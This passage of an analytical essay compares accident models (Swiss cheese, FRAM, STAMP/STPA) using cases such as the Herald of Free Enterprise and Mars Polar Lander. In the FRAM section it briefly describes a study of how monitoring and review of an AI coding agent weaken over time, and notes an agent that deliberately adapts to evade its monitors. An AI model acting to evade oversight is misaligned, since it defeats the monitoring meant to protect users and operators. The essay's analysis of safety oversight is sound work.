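The check is the most telling of the four. An instruction of July 1984 required the officer supervising loading on the main vehicle deck to make sure that the bow doors were shut before the ship left port. According to The Maritime Executive's *Remembering the Herald of Free Enterprise*, crews regularly flouted the instruction and took it to mean that somebody should be standing ready to close the doors. UK P&I Club's *The capsizing of the Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ship insurer's account, helps explain why. Closing the doors took about three minutes, there was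 pressure to depart, and the chief officer, who was the loading officer that evening, was due at another station. The looser check saved those minutes and normally did no harm, because the assistant bosun usually turned up to close the doors.

The master, like all the ship's masters, took the absence of a report to mean that all was well. He would therefore hear nothing whether the doors were shut or nobody had looked, so the practice removed the last chance of noticing that they were open.

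An open door was not always enough to sink a ferry. In October 1983 the assistant bosun of a sister ship had also slept through the call, leaving both bow and stern doors open. Engineering X's *Ro-ro passenger ferry safety* identifies other factors in 1987: the *Herald* was low at the bow, quickly picked up speed, and was turning. This fits what Praetorius and colleagues concluded, that a combination of variations capsized the ship. They traced much of the resonance to how the company organised work and how crew, shore staff and managers communicated. Among other measures, they proposed a clear division of labour during loading, standing orders suited to each voyage, and a system through which crew could report missing technical support.

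They admit that they found no new causes, which they attribute mainly to having only the official report to work from. That report had already blamed the company's management, and Reason had found the overwork and schedule pressure without FRAM. The case shows how FRAM redescribes an accident that people already understood fairly well, but it is weak evidence that FRAM uncovers things others miss.

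The man asleep when he should have been closing the doors also fits awkwardly with the idea that nothing has to fail. On Hollnagel's timing scale, this is "not at all", which other analysts call an ordinary omission. The officer's looser check and the master's reliance on silence fit the theory much better.

### Barriers as functions

Most accident reports classify each barrier as having held or failed. This works for the steel doors of the *Herald*, which were fully open, but it works less well for the chief officer's check. The usual check was weaker than the instruction required, and its value depended on whether the assistant bosun was coming to close the doors. An inspector would have been wrong either to count it as a working barrier or to leave it out.

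A check like this is a function with its own aspects. It needs a signal to begin, people and time to carry it out, and instructions to follow, all of which come from other people's work. It can therefore get weaker without anyone deciding to weaken it, for example when the timetable becomes tighter. The holes in Reason's model also open, close and move, and FRAM adds a way to trace what moves them.

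The same upstream function may also supply several barriers at once. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) used FRAM to model an AI coding agent in a generic AI company. In their model, setting policies and permissions shapes the agent's restrictions, the review of its code and the monitoring of its activity. Over months, exceptions accumulate, reviewers face more code, and somebody removes alert rules that never seem to catch anything. Each change is reasonable but reduces the margin of safety. Monitoring also takes place after a session ends, so its warning may arrive when the code is already in use. Carlucci and colleagues based the model on public documents and have not confirmed that this drift occurs in practice.

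Thinking of barriers this way can change the remedy. Another officer checking the *Herald*'s doors would have been in the same hurry as the first. If the master had instead waited for a positive report that the doors were shut, the ship would have stayed in port when no report came. Such a report can also become a formality, so someone would have had to monitor how the crew made it in practice.

### Effort, judgement and numbers

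FRAM takes a lot of work. Patriarca and colleagues reviewed 193 documents and say that analysts need access to front-line staff and that the diagram of a large system can become overwhelming. They also report that FRAM has "no clear stop rules". Hollnagel's guide does let analysts stop at background functions, which they declare steady, but they still have to judge which functions are steady enough.

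FRAM's website, in *Strengths & Weaknesses*, replies that any new method seems slow and difficult at first. That was a better answer in 2004 than it is now. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a study of infusions at a veterinary hospital, still describes the method as demanding and time-consuming. It also reports that deciding whether something was a precondition or a resource could seem "somewhat semantic". Hollnagel says of a similar choice, between inputs and preconditions, that it need not matter as long as the item is somewhere in the model.

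Analysts' judgement affects more than the labels, though. Carlucci and colleagues accept that other analysts would plausibly draw a different system and find different hazards, and they defend the method as a way of making such judgements open to inspection. That defence requires analysts to write down what they did. Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues (2026), in *Building a functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) in healthcare*, reviewed 68 healthcare studies and found that only 20 reported at least one aspect of each of the four steps. Most (85%) explained what data they based their functions on, but the studies interpreted variability and its combined effect differently. "Functional resonance" refers to that combined effect, so two studies that both report finding it may not have found the same thing.

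Engineers tend to object instead that FRAM in its original form gives no probabilities. According to *An “intelligent” FMV (Fram Model Visualiser)*, an article about FRAM's drawing software, they regard this as disqualifying, while human-factors specialists see no need for numbers. The website states that numbers are possible but would have to express how likely a function is to vary, not to fail.

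Many people have tried to supply them. Some assign scores to variations and run Monte Carlo simulations, which draw values at random thousands of times to see which functions vary most. Others use fuzzy logic, which turns graded judgements such as "rather poor conditions" into numbers. A third group uses formal verification, in which software checks whether any combination of variations would break a stated safety requirement, but the computing effort has limited this to small models. Ale and Slater suggest treating the couplings as conditional probabilities, so that one function's chance of success depends on how others went. *FRAMalyse* (Grabbe and Du, 2025) presents an open tool for quantitative analysis. None of these approaches has become standard.

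The difficulty is partly a lack of data. To say how dangerous a variation is, an analyst needs to know how often it happens without an accident, and hardly anyone records that. On the *Herald*, the analyst would need to know how many times a loading officer left early and someone still closed the doors. Ale and Slater discuss this problem and add that real systems normally do not fail, so a model that behaves like a real system will normally show no path to failure, and may be just as hard to understand. They allow that such a model could still be useful, because a computer can run it much faster than real time and may reveal rare failures before they happen in the real system.

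The method's scope is also limited. The variation Hollnagel describes comes from people doing their best in imperfect conditions and from mostly stable machines. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop the assumption of stable technology for their coding agent, whose output varies a good deal. They also point out that FRAM was not designed for an agent that deliberately adapts its behaviour to evade the people monitoring it.

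## Leveson's argument that accidents are failures of control

Nancy Leveson began studying accidents through her work on software. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she recalls that in her first week on a computer science faculty, a safety engineer at Hughes Aircraft phoned to ask about "software safety" on a torpedo project. She told him she knew nothing about the subject, but she went on to work on it for thirty years. By about 2000 she was discouraged, because engineers were diligently analysing hazards with methods developed when machines were simpler and had no computers, and she could not see that this was preventing many accidents.

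Leveson starts from engineered systems, whereas Hollnagel starts from people's everyday adjustments. She objects that resilience has to be built into a system as a whole and cannot depend mainly on what its operators do. She published her own model in *A new accident model for engineering safer systems* (2004), and the book expands it.

1. Safety is an emergent property of a whole system, while reliability can belong to a single part.
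2. Some accidents happen although no part has failed.
3. More reliable parts therefore cannot prevent every accident.
4. What prevents accidents is enforcing constraints on how the parts behave and interact.

### Safety and reliability

Leveson defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over a given time and in given conditions. She defines safety as the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. An engineer can estimate a valve's reliability by testing it on a bench, but its safety depends on the plant around it. Leveson thinks it is meaningless to ask whether the valve is safe without that context.

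A system can be reliable but unsafe, or safe but unreliable. A chemical plant may make its product very reliably while leaking toxic material into the neighbourhood. A train that stops whenever it loses contact with the signals is unreliable but safe. Sometimes an engineer has to trade one property for the other. A stronger tank will burst less often, but at a higher pressure, so each burst may do more damage.

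Decisions that are sound on their own can also be dangerous in combination. Leveson notes that the loading ramp at Zeebrugge could not reach the upper vehicle deck of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* at high spring tides, so the crew filled the forward ballast tanks to lower the bow. This was a good solution to the loading problem, but it became much more dangerous when the bow doors, which someone else was responsible for closing, were left open.

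The contrast between whole and part is a little too neat, though. A whole system can also be reliable, as the polluting plant shows, and a single part can be safe or unsafe in some ways by itself. *An STPA Primer* (2013), a tutorial whose main chapters Leveson wrote, gives the example of sharp edges. The more important difference is that reliability is measured against written requirements and safety against losses. If the plant's requirements had included "never release toxic material", the plant would have been unreliable as well as unsafe. So the distinction matters most where the requirements are wrong or incomplete, which Leveson thinks is the usual problem when software contributes to an accident.

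### The batch reactor

Her main example is an accident at a chemical plant in England. IChemE's *Black Boxes and Accident Investigations* gives a fuller account. It is an October 1981 issue of the safety newsletter that the engineer Trevor Kletz produced at the chemical company ICI, which did not own the plant.

A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into a reactor, where the catalyst set off a reaction that gave off heat. It also controlled the flow of cooling water to the reflux condenser, which turns hot vapour from the reactor back into liquid. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere on the plant, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm.

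One day, the computer had just added catalyst and was starting to increase the cooling water when a signal indicated that a gearbox was low on oil. As instructed, the computer sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, which kept the water at a low rate. The operators investigated and found that the oil level was normal and the signal was false, but by then the reactor had overheated. The relief valve opened and discharged the reactor's contents into the atmosphere.

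The instruction would have been reasonable for a plant in steady operation, which stays much the same if nobody touches it. But just after the catalyst is added, the reaction produces increasing heat, and an unchanged flow of water can't remove it fast enough. Kletz blamed the habit of giving "blanket instructions" to computers or people. He wanted designers to consider each fault separately, in each phase of operation.

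Leveson says that no component failed in this accident, and that more reliable components would not have prevented it. Kletz's account shows that this is not quite right, because the low-oil signal was false, which Leveson leaves out. A sensor that reports low oil when the level is normal has failed by her own definition. With a better sensor, the reactor would not have overheated that day.

But the false signal weakens her argument only a little. The computer would have done the same if the oil really had been low, and almost any other minor fault at that moment would have had the same result. The sensor also had nothing to do with cooling. So the case supports the slightly weaker claim that a trivial fault can cause a serious accident because the system responds to it exactly as designed.

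### Mars Polar Lander

NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999, is a clearer example. Sensors in its legs were supposed to detect touchdown so that the software could shut down the descent engines. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors produced brief false signals. Leveson describes such noise in the signals as normal and expected, so the legs had not failed. The software had not failed either, because its engineers had been told that such signals meant the spacecraft had landed. It shut down the engines about 130 feet above the surface, and the lander hit the ground at about 50 miles an hour, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*.

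MIT OpenCourseWare's *Week 2 Class Notes*, from a course on system safety, add that this software was not supposed to be running yet, but its engineers had decided to start it early to even out the load on the processor. The decision made sense for the processor, but it exposed the software to signals it would not otherwise have received.

The explanation is probable but not certain. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* reports that the review board found compelling evidence for an early engine shutdown but had no flight data to confirm it. The lander had no telemetry for the descent because of a project decision that JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000) examines.

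In a third case from the class notes, a Navy pilot followed a test plan to aim at the aircraft ahead and fire a dummy missile. Nobody involved knew that the software would switch to another missile if the selected one was in a poor position. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead.

### Better parts and extra barriers

If an accident can happen without any part failing, then more reliable parts cannot prevent every accident. This doesn't establish how many accidents happen that way. Leveson believes that they are becoming more common and that they include most accidents involving software, but she argues from cases and gives no count.

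Backup parts can also cause problems. Leveson cites an experimental NASA aircraft that carried two versions of its control software so that an error in one would not be fatal. Every software problem engineers found during flight tests came from the system that managed the two versions, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

Her argument has less force against adding a barrier of a different kind. A separate device that turned the cooling water fully on whenever the reactor got too hot would probably have prevented the release, even with no improvement to the existing parts. Kletz told designers to ask what "independent back-up systems" a plant might need. Leveson does not object to such barriers, and the *Primer* lists interlocks, redundancy and fail-safe design among the ways to control a hazard. The separate device would have helped because it responds to the dangerous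 condition, whereas a second computer with the same instruction would also have left the water flow unchanged.

### Constraints and control loops

Leveson calls her accident model STAMP. Its most basic concept is the safety constraint, a limit on what a system may do, such as "the power must never be on while the access door is open". Constraints differ from the system's purpose. A chemical plant exists to make chemicals, under the constraint that it must not poison its neighbours. Constraints can conflict. The doors of an automated train must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, but passengers must be able to open them anywhere in an emergency.

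Leveson's 2004 constraint for the reactor is that water must be flowing to the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow, so the software must open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Taken literally, this would not have been enough, because some water was already flowing when the alarm sounded. The *Primer* has a stricter version, in which the water valve must be *fully* open before the catalyst valve opens. Under that rule, the reactor would have had full cooling with the controls left as they were. An engineer who follows the theory will look for a constraint but may still word it incorrectly.

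Something then has to enforce the constraint, and STAMP describes this as a control loop.

| Part of the loop | What it does | In the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Decides what to do and gives commands | The computer |
| Actuator | Carries out the commands | The mechanisms that move the valves |
| Controlled process | Changes in response | The reaction and its cooling |
| Sensor | Reports the state of the process | Instruments around the plant |

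The controller, whether a person or a machine, needs a process model, which represents how the process works and its current state. A thermostat's model may hold only the current temperature and the setting. An air traffic controller needs a much larger one, with the position and course of every aircraft. Feedback from the sensors keeps the model up to date.

A controller with a wrong process model can give a command that would be right if the model were accurate. Shutting down the engines is correct after a landing, and the Mars Polar Lander's software had recorded a landing before the spacecraft reached the ground. People make the same kind of mistake. In 1995 the pilots of an American Airlines jet near Cali, Colombia, wanted to fly towards a radio beacon called Rozo. Their chart labelled it R, so one of them typed R into the flight computer. The computer used R for a different beacon,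 near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains and crashed.

Poor feedback is a common cause of wrong process models. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators relied on an indicator that showed whether a valve had received power, not whether it had moved. When a process has more than one controller, the controllers' models also have to agree. At Überlingen, the models of TCAS and the controller on the ground differed.

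### The hierarchy of controllers

The computer at the reactor was controlled by an operator, who was supervised by managers. Leveson extends this hierarchy up through regulators, insurers, unions and courts to legislatures. Each level sets constraints for the one below, as laws, company standards or operating procedures, and needs reports back to know whether they work. Control can be inadequate at any level because nobody set a constraint, nobody communicated it, or the people below did not enforce it. It can also come too late, because standards sometimes take years to change and engineers may be building different systems by then.

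She draws two such hierarchies side by side, one for developing a system and one for operating it. The developers have to tell the operators what they assumed about how people would use the system, and the operators have to report what actually happens. The reactor accident began on the development side. Whoever gave the programmers their instruction did not give them a constraint about cooling, and the programmers could hardly have been expected to work out the chemistry themselves.

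Leveson therefore uses "control" much more broadly than people do in ordinary speech. In an analysis of an accident at Shell's Moerdijk plant, she explains that policies and procedures control behaviour indirectly, and that control does not mean a rigid chain of command. The *Primer* also counts insurance, culture and self-interest as controls, and suggests that the most effective control is to design a system so that people benefit from behaving safely.

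### STPA on the reactor

STPA applies these ideas before an accident happens. Thomas (2020), in *STPA Introduction*, divides it into four steps: define the purpose of the analysis, model the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and identify the scenarios that could lead to a loss. Leveson's 2011 book describes the same work but numbers only the last two steps.

The reactor has become a standard teaching exercise. Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial* begins with two losses, deaths from toxic exposure and economic loss. The matching hazards are a release of the toxic chemical and an inability to make the product. The control structure has three levels. The operator starts and stops the process, the computer opens and closes the two valves, and the valves act on the plant.

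In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could be unsafe, which can happen in four ways. These examples come from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, a lecture from the same course.

| Form of unsafe control action | Example in the reactor |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The computer does not open the water valve when the catalyst valve is open |
| Given when unsafe | The computer opens the catalyst valve when the water valve is not open |
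| Wrong timing or order | The computer closes the water valve before the catalyst valve closes |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The computer stops opening the water valve before it is fully open |

The bottom row is close to what happened. The analyst turns each entry into a constraint, for example that the computer must not close the water valve while the catalyst valve is open.

In the last step, the analyst searches the control loop for reasons each unsafe command might occur. The computer's instructions may be flawed, or its process model may be wrong because a sensor is slow or missing. The analyst also considers correct commands that have no effect, for instance because a valve is stuck. The *Primer* suggests adding a flow meter, so that the computer opens the catalyst valve only when water is moving through the pipe.

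One strength of this procedure is that the analyst doesn't have to anticipate the gearbox fault. An analyst who asks what could make the computer stop opening the water valve too soon has a good chance of finding the instruction to leave everything alone, whatever fault triggers it. Kletz's advice to consider every fault separately requires a list of faults, and an analyst might not have thought a low oil reading worth including.

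Still, these exercises were written with knowledge of how the accident happened, and even so the *Primer*'s answers have gaps. Its process model for the computer treats each valve as either open or closed, which leaves out the partly open valve in the actual accident. The plant is either "OK" or "Not OK", so a gearbox low on oil counts the same as a loss of cooling. This is very like the blanket treatment of faults that Kletz objected to. The *Primer* also requires the catalyst valve to be closed before the water valve closes, but catalyst already in the reactor may go on reacting. STPA prompts the right questions here, but the analyst still needs to know some chemistry to answer them.

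### A hole in the requirements review

A defender of the Swiss cheese model could reply that the reactor fits the model, because design review was one of the plant's layers of defense and that layer had a hole.

The facts support this reply better than Leveson's version suggests. According to Kletz, engineers had carried out a hazard and operability type of study, in which a team asks what would result from deviations such as too little flow or too much pressure. They treated the computer as a "black box" because they did not understand what went on inside it. In Reason's terms this is a latent condition, and somebody could have corrected it before the plant ran.

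The Mars Polar Lander's defenses had an even plainer hole. Warwick writes in a news report on the investigation that engineers missed the false signals in testing because they had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly. They did not repeat the tests with the correct wiring. Someone who thinks in layers would ask about testing almost at once, and the remedy is obvious. In both cases the layered picture adds more than a label, because it leads an investigator to ask why nobody caught the flaw.

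A drawing of slices is less help in finding out what the flaw was. Any design error can be described as one the review missed, so "a hole in the review" applies equally well to the reactor, the lander and a train whose doors open between stations. To prevent another such accident, the reviewers need to know how a reading from a gearbox could hold back the cooling water. That depends on how the emergency instruction, the valves and the reaction interact, which the drawing doesn't show.

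STAMP is not the only way to work this out. Kletz did it in 1981 with the ordinary vocabulary of hazard and operability studies. He told reviewers to ask exactly what the computer would do for every possible deviation, and what would happen next. The *Primer* classes those studies among the traditional methods that assume a chain of events. In this case, at least, a traditional method would probably have been enough if the team had examined what the computer would do.

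### Whether "inadequate control" fits everything

Leveson's own phrase is just as easy to apply after the fact. The space shuttle *Challenger* was lost in 1986 after a rubber seal, the O-ring, let hot gas escape from a joint in a booster rocket. In Leveson's terms, the O-ring did not adequately control the release of gas. She accepts that it was also a failed component, as most people would call it, but she counts component failures among the things a control structure has to handle, along with outside disturbances and unsafe interactions.

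It is hard to think of an accident that would not count as a failure of control. Even a meteorite that hits a house is a disturbance that nobody controlled. The *Primer* explains why: "By definition, then, accidents occur when the safety constraints are not enforced." If that is true by definition, no accident can be evidence for or against it. Much the same is true of the Swiss cheese model, as Reason conceded. Leveson's formal hypothesis in 2004 was the more modest claim that systems theory is "a useful way to analyze accidents".

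An explanation of the accident has to give the details of how control failed. "Control of the temperature was inadequate" only repeats that the reactor overheated. It is much more informative to say that the software could add catalyst before the cooling was fully on, and that any fault would then stop the cooling from increasing. This explanation could be wrong, and an engineer could test it on a simulator. If it is right, a different minor fault at the same moment would also make the reactor overheat, while the same false signal would do no harm once the water was fully on.

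Leveson analyzes the *Challenger* accident the same way. She asks why engineers chose the joint that failed, and how managers responded to signs of erosion on earlier flights and to engineers' concerns about cold weather. An investigator can answer these questions, though the answers may be wrong.

Hindsight remains a problem, because anyone who knows how an accident happened can write a constraint that would have prevented it or find holes in the layers of defense. A better test of either approach is whether analysts using it find the dangerous scenarios without knowing about the accident.

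### How STPA has done in comparisons

The *Primer* describes several comparisons of STPA with older methods, all favourable to STPA. The most convincing is from the Electric Power Research Institute, an American research body. Experts in fault trees, event trees, STPA and several other methods each analysed the same nuclear plant design, without knowing that an accident had already happened at a plant of that design. Only the STPA analysis found the accident scenario.

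Other results are harder to interpret. A team using an older method took a year to find 75 hazardous scenarios for a blood gas analyser that its maker had recalled, and missed the one behind the recall. One person using STPA found 175 in two weeks, including nine that led to the behaviour behind the recall. But that person was an MIT student writing a thesis on STPA, years after the older analysis. Some of the extra scenarios may also be trivial or very unlikely, so the longer list is not necessarily better.

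An early industrial use, on the American missile defence system, is more persuasive because it had practical consequences. After engineers had analysed the system with standard methods, two people spent three months looking for ways it could launch a missile inadvertently, and found enough flaws to delay deployment by six months. In many of the scenarios they found, every component was working as intended.

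Most of these accounts come from Leveson and her colleagues, and the Electric Power Research Institute's study covered one plant and one accident. They are still better evidence for her approach than explanations of past accidents as failures of control, however many there are.

STPA does not estimate how likely a scenario is, and Leveson regards this as an advantage. She argues that one can calculate the probability of an accident in a complex system only by leaving out causes that are not random or for which nobody has data. The reactor's instruction, for example, had no failure rate, since the computer would have held back the water every time a fault arrived at that moment. But faults do arrive at some rate, and a plant manager with money for only one of two repairs has to judge which scenario is more likely.

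## What "linear" means, and which accident models are linear

Hollnagel and Leveson both call the Swiss cheese model linear and regard that as a serious fault. Each also calls the other's model linear. Safety writers use the word in at least five senses, and a model can be linear in one sense but not in the others.

### Five meanings

The plainest meaning of "linear" is that events happen in a fixed order. Heinrich's dominoes are linear in this sense because the fault in the person always comes before the unsafe act, and the unsafe act before the accident.

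"Linear" can also mean that each event causes the next. Leveson's lecture slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, define the arrow between two events as "is necessary and sufficient for". A cause is necessary if the effect would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it guarantees the effect. Oxygen is necessary for a fire but not sufficient, since it is present in most rooms without causing one. Few real causes are both. Leveson gives the example of smoking, which by this standard does not cause lung cancer, because many smokers never get the disease and some people who get it never smoked.

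A third meaning is that influence runs only one way. In her 2020 paper, Leveson defines linear causality as A causing B while B has no demonstrable effect on A. A heater with a thermostat is not linear in this sense, because the heater warms the room and the warmth then switches off the heater. Bow ties, a popular kind of safety diagram, join a fault tree to an event tree, with the dangerous event in the middle. They leave out such loops. *Building Nonlinear, Systemic Bow Ties, Using Functional Barriers* (2024) calls the combined trees "acyclic digraphs", which are diagrams of arrows in which no path leads back to its start.

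In mathematics, effects in a linear relation are proportional to causes, so doubling the input doubles the output. Accidents often break this rule. *The complexity of failure* (Dekker, Cilliers and Hofmeyr, 2011) gives the example of a Singapore Airlines crew who tried to take off from a closed runway at Taipei. A burnt-out taxiway light and exceptionally bad weather were small changes, but they contributed to a disaster.

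The usual calculation for layered barriers, which multiplies their failure probabilities, is also not linear in the mathematical sense. If three independent safeguards each become twice as likely to miss a dangerous request, the chance that all three miss it is multiplied by eight. The calculation may still be flawed for reasons unrelated to linearity.

Finally, people call an analysis linear when it studies the parts of a system separately and then combines the results. According to Leveson's slides, this assumes that the parts behave the same alone as they do together, that feedback doesn't matter, and that it is enough to examine interactions two at a time. Dekker and colleagues make a similar point by distinguishing complicated things from complex ones. A jet airliner is complicated, but mechanics can take it apart and reassemble it. In service it becomes part of a complex system, in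 which tired crews, uneven training and different languages all affect how people fly it.

| | Dominoes | Fault tree | Swiss cheese, 1990 | Swiss cheese, 1997 | FRAM | STAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Yes | No | Yes | Only in the drawing | No | No |
| Each event brings about the next | In the picture, but not in Heinrich's text | Only where one failure is enough | Loosely | No | No | No |
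| One-way influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Effects in proportion to causes | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Studied part by part | Yes | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Partly |

None of the six models makes effects proportional to causes. Even in the domino model, a light push can topple a long row. Some of the other entries are matters of degree. For example, a FRAM analyst describes functions one at a time before connecting them, and a STAMP analyst lists controllers separately but judges their commands by their effect on the whole process.

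### The case against layers

Leveson explained her comparison with dominoes most fully in 2020, using the example of an exploding tank. Moisture gets in and corrodes the metal, the weakened metal gives way under too much pressure, and flying fragments injure someone. Engineers can put protections between these steps, such as a desiccant to keep the inside dry and a screen to catch the fragments. Leveson argues that drawing these protections as slices of cheese, with holes where they fail, changes only the picture, because the failures still happen in order, each leads to the next, and the hazard cannot skip a slice.

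Her other complaint is that a chain leaves out the reasons for its own events. The class notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the Swiss cheese model as just a chain of events, with no explanation of "why" they occurred. Leveson's slides illustrate the danger with the Boeing 737 MAX. After two crashes, Boeing's chief executive said that accidents always involve a chain of events and that a software fix could break this one. Leveson wanted to know about competition with Airbus, the lack of a backup for a critical sensor, and whether the regulator had enough resources. She admitted she was speculating, because the accident reports were not yet available. A company might still like to think in chains because it has to break only one link and can choose which.

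The objection therefore has three premises. The first is that the Swiss cheese model describes a chain of failures, each leading to the next. The second is that such a chain leaves out feedback and the pressures behind the failures. The third is that accidents in complex systems come largely from that feedback and those pressures. If all three are true, an investigator who relies on the model will miss much of what causes these accidents.

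Dekker traces the problem back to the seventeenth century. He thinks investigators have inherited a "Newtonian" view of the world as a machine. Dekker and colleagues list its assumptions:

- A system fails because one of its parts failed.
- Every effect has a cause, and a large effect has a large cause.
- Anyone who knew enough about the starting conditions could have foreseen the outcome.
- An investigator can trace events backwards to where they began.
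- There is one true account of what happened.

They argue that defense in depth belongs to this view because it divides a system along a line to find the broken layer.

Their examples are mostly of people looking for one culprit. After a TWA Boeing 747 crashed off New York, investigators searched for the "eureka part", a broken component that would explain everything. Dekker and colleagues report that the investigators never found it, and that their agency's chairman thought the agency's credibility was at stake. They also cite an analysis of investigated American aviation accidents from 1999 to 2006, in which people were the only reported cause in 81% of cases. This is good evidence that investigators like simple explanations, but it does not count against the Swiss cheese model in particular. Reason had been arguing since 1990 that investigators should not stop at the last person to make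 a mistake.

### Necessary and sufficient causes

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, answered both critics in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins, 2023), an essay for a volume in Reason's honour. He argues that the comparison with dominoes confuses two kinds of cause. The fall of the first domino is sufficient for the fall of the last, as long as nobody interferes. But when one barrier fails, the next will normally hold and prevent an accident. Each barrier's failure is necessary for the accident, but none is sufficient.

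He calls these "but-for" causes, since the accident would not have happened but for them. Every accident has an infinite number of them. For example, a worker would not have been injured if he had stayed at home that day, but nobody learns much from that. Hopkins thinks investigators should concentrate on but-for causes that somebody can control, and that the Swiss cheese model helps them do so.

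Even Heinrich did not think accidents worked like dominoes. Hopkins quotes him as writing that, "happily", the first event does not always set off the rest. A person with faults may never act unsafely, and an unsafe act may not lead to an accident. So if a chain requires each event to guarantee the next, his theory was not a chain either. Apart from one instance, he made no further use of the dominoes in the book.

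Leveson's own tank example does not meet her definition. Weakened metal bursts only if the pressure is also too high, so weakness is not sufficient. She says a linear chain may contain "ANDs" like this one, as well as "ORs", but where either of two events would be enough, neither is necessary. The protective screen is there so that the tank can burst without hurting anyone, which means a burst is not sufficient for injury either. If she relaxed the definition so that a link meant only that one event helps to cause another, the tank would be a chain. A row of barriers would not be, since nothing in the Swiss cheese picture makes a hole in one slice produce a hole in the next.

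She also writes that it is unclear how the picture could show an AND, but that seems to be mainly what it shows. An accident needs a hole in the first slice *and* the second *and* all the others, while any one hole will do within each slice. This is the logic of a simple fault tree, and order plays no part in it. If a fire spreads because the alarm and the sprinkler both failed, the logic is the same whichever is listed first.

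So Hopkins is right that a row of barriers is not a row of dominoes. His reply works less well for Reason's 1990 version, which does contain a loose causal chain, since bad decisions can lead to poor training, which can lead to unsafe acts. Hopkins also concedes in a footnote that barriers sometimes depend on each other so completely that when one collapses, the rest do too. He adds that this "is not the fault of the model", which is true, but it means that some real accidents are more like falling dominoes than the model suggests.

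The but-for test can also miss causes. Suppose a dial is both badly lit and wrongly labelled, and either problem alone would have led an operator to misread it. Neither is a but-for cause, because the other would have produced the same mistake, but it would still make sense to fix both. Another footnote in the essay discusses causes like smoking, which make an outcome more likely without being necessary for it. Long hours and tight budgets are often causes of this kind. They probably make many holes more likely, but it can be hard to show that any particular hole would not have existed without them.

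### Newton's third law

In his 2015 book *Safety Differently*, Dekker bases the idea that causes must match their effects on Newton's third law, which states that every action has an equal and opposite reaction. Hopkins replies with the example of a gun. When a finger presses the trigger, the trigger presses back equally hard. The law requires only this, not that the force of the finger equal the death of the person shot.

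Hopkins is right about the physics, and he could have gone further. Newton's law of gravity is not linear in the mathematical sense, and when three bodies pull on each other, a tiny difference at the start can become a huge one later. The bodies also all affect one another, which is a form of feedback. "Newtonian" is therefore a poor name for the habits Dekker dislikes, but the habits may still be common. People do tend to look for a big cause after a big disaster.

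Dekker further argues that going back over old accidents to find their causes has little value, because the past does not fully determine the future. Predicting the next accident would require knowing a set of conditions sufficient for it, but knowing one necessary cause of the last accident can be enough to make another less likely. For example, a warning light on the bridge can make a ship less likely to sail with its bow doors open, even if nobody can predict when that would happen.

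Dekker's last charge is that Descartes's separation of mind from matter leads investigators to accept human error as an explanation without asking what caused it. Hopkins points out that someone using the Swiss cheese model would also look for physical causes of the error, such as poor lighting on a dial. The critics have misread Reason on this point.

### What Reason's drawings leave out

Leveson's complaint that the model doesn't explain why the holes exist is fair for some drawings of the model but not others. Hopkins notes that Reason's 1997 book contains two versions, five pages apart. The fuller one has the triangle beneath the barriers, which is meant to explain the holes. The other has only the slices, with holes due to active failures and latent conditions, and doesn't show where those come from. Hopkins thinks this second version is better known because it looks more like cheese.

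Larouzee and Le Coze make a similar defence, and say that, as far as they know, critics have attacked only the simple drawing of 2000. That is a little too strong, since Leveson describes the target of her 2020 paper as the model Reason proposed in 1990. Larouzee and Le Coze also found a version from 1995 that runs from top to bottom, has double-headed arrows for feedback, and describes an accident as a loss of control over risks. This is close to what Leveson later proposed.

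Reason soon abandoned the 1995 drawing, and Larouzee and Le Coze know of no later publication that uses it. The drawing is good evidence that Reason understood feedback, but it doesn't help an investigator who learned the model from the Swiss cheese diagram, in which every arrow runs one way.

In the 2006 Eurocontrol report, Reason and his co-authors said that they had not intended the slices to suggest a serial order. That is believable and fits the model's logic. They also conceded a more serious point, that the model does not explain how the conditions combine. An investigator may establish that five holes were open at once and still not know whether any of them were related.

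Reason continued to think of the model as systemic, and Larouzee and Le Coze agree because it covers the whole organisation, including senior managers. But a model can cover a whole organisation and still lack feedback, with all its arrows pointing the same way. Larouzee and Le Coze would rather set aside whether the model is linear or systemic and look at its influence on practice. That seems reasonable for someone deciding how to teach safety to hospital staff, but less so for someone who has to explain an accident in which every barrier appears to have worked.

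### Two landings

Two airliners that ran off the ends of their runways come close to that description. Both had thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow an aircraft after landing. Deploying them in the air would be dangerous, so the aircraft's control system does not allow it until the system detects a landing.

At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway and its wheels skimmed over the water. Partly for this reason, the software registered the aircraft as still flying. The pilots tried to use the thrust reversers, but the software blocked the command, and the aircraft ran off the runway into a small hill. Leveson argues that neither the software nor the crew failed, because both did what they were instructed to do.

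In 2012, a Tupolev Tu-204 touched down in Moscow softly and a little late, in a crosswind. The switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate, so the reversers stayed shut. The pilots thought the reversers were opening as usual, and with little runway left, they increased engine power to stop sooner. With the reversers shut, this pushed the aircraft forwards, and it hit a highway embankment. An investigator might well say that the pilots failed to check the reversers, so Warsaw is the better example of an accident without a failure.

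Either story is easy to tell as a sequence of events. The same is true of every accident once it has happened, so letting investigators write down a sequence is not much of an objection to a model. Leveson's full name for the model she rejects is the "linear chain-of-*failure*-events" model, and these landings are evidence mainly against the "failure" part. She recognises this when she discusses hazard and operability studies, which look for deviations as well as failures but are still linear in her view.

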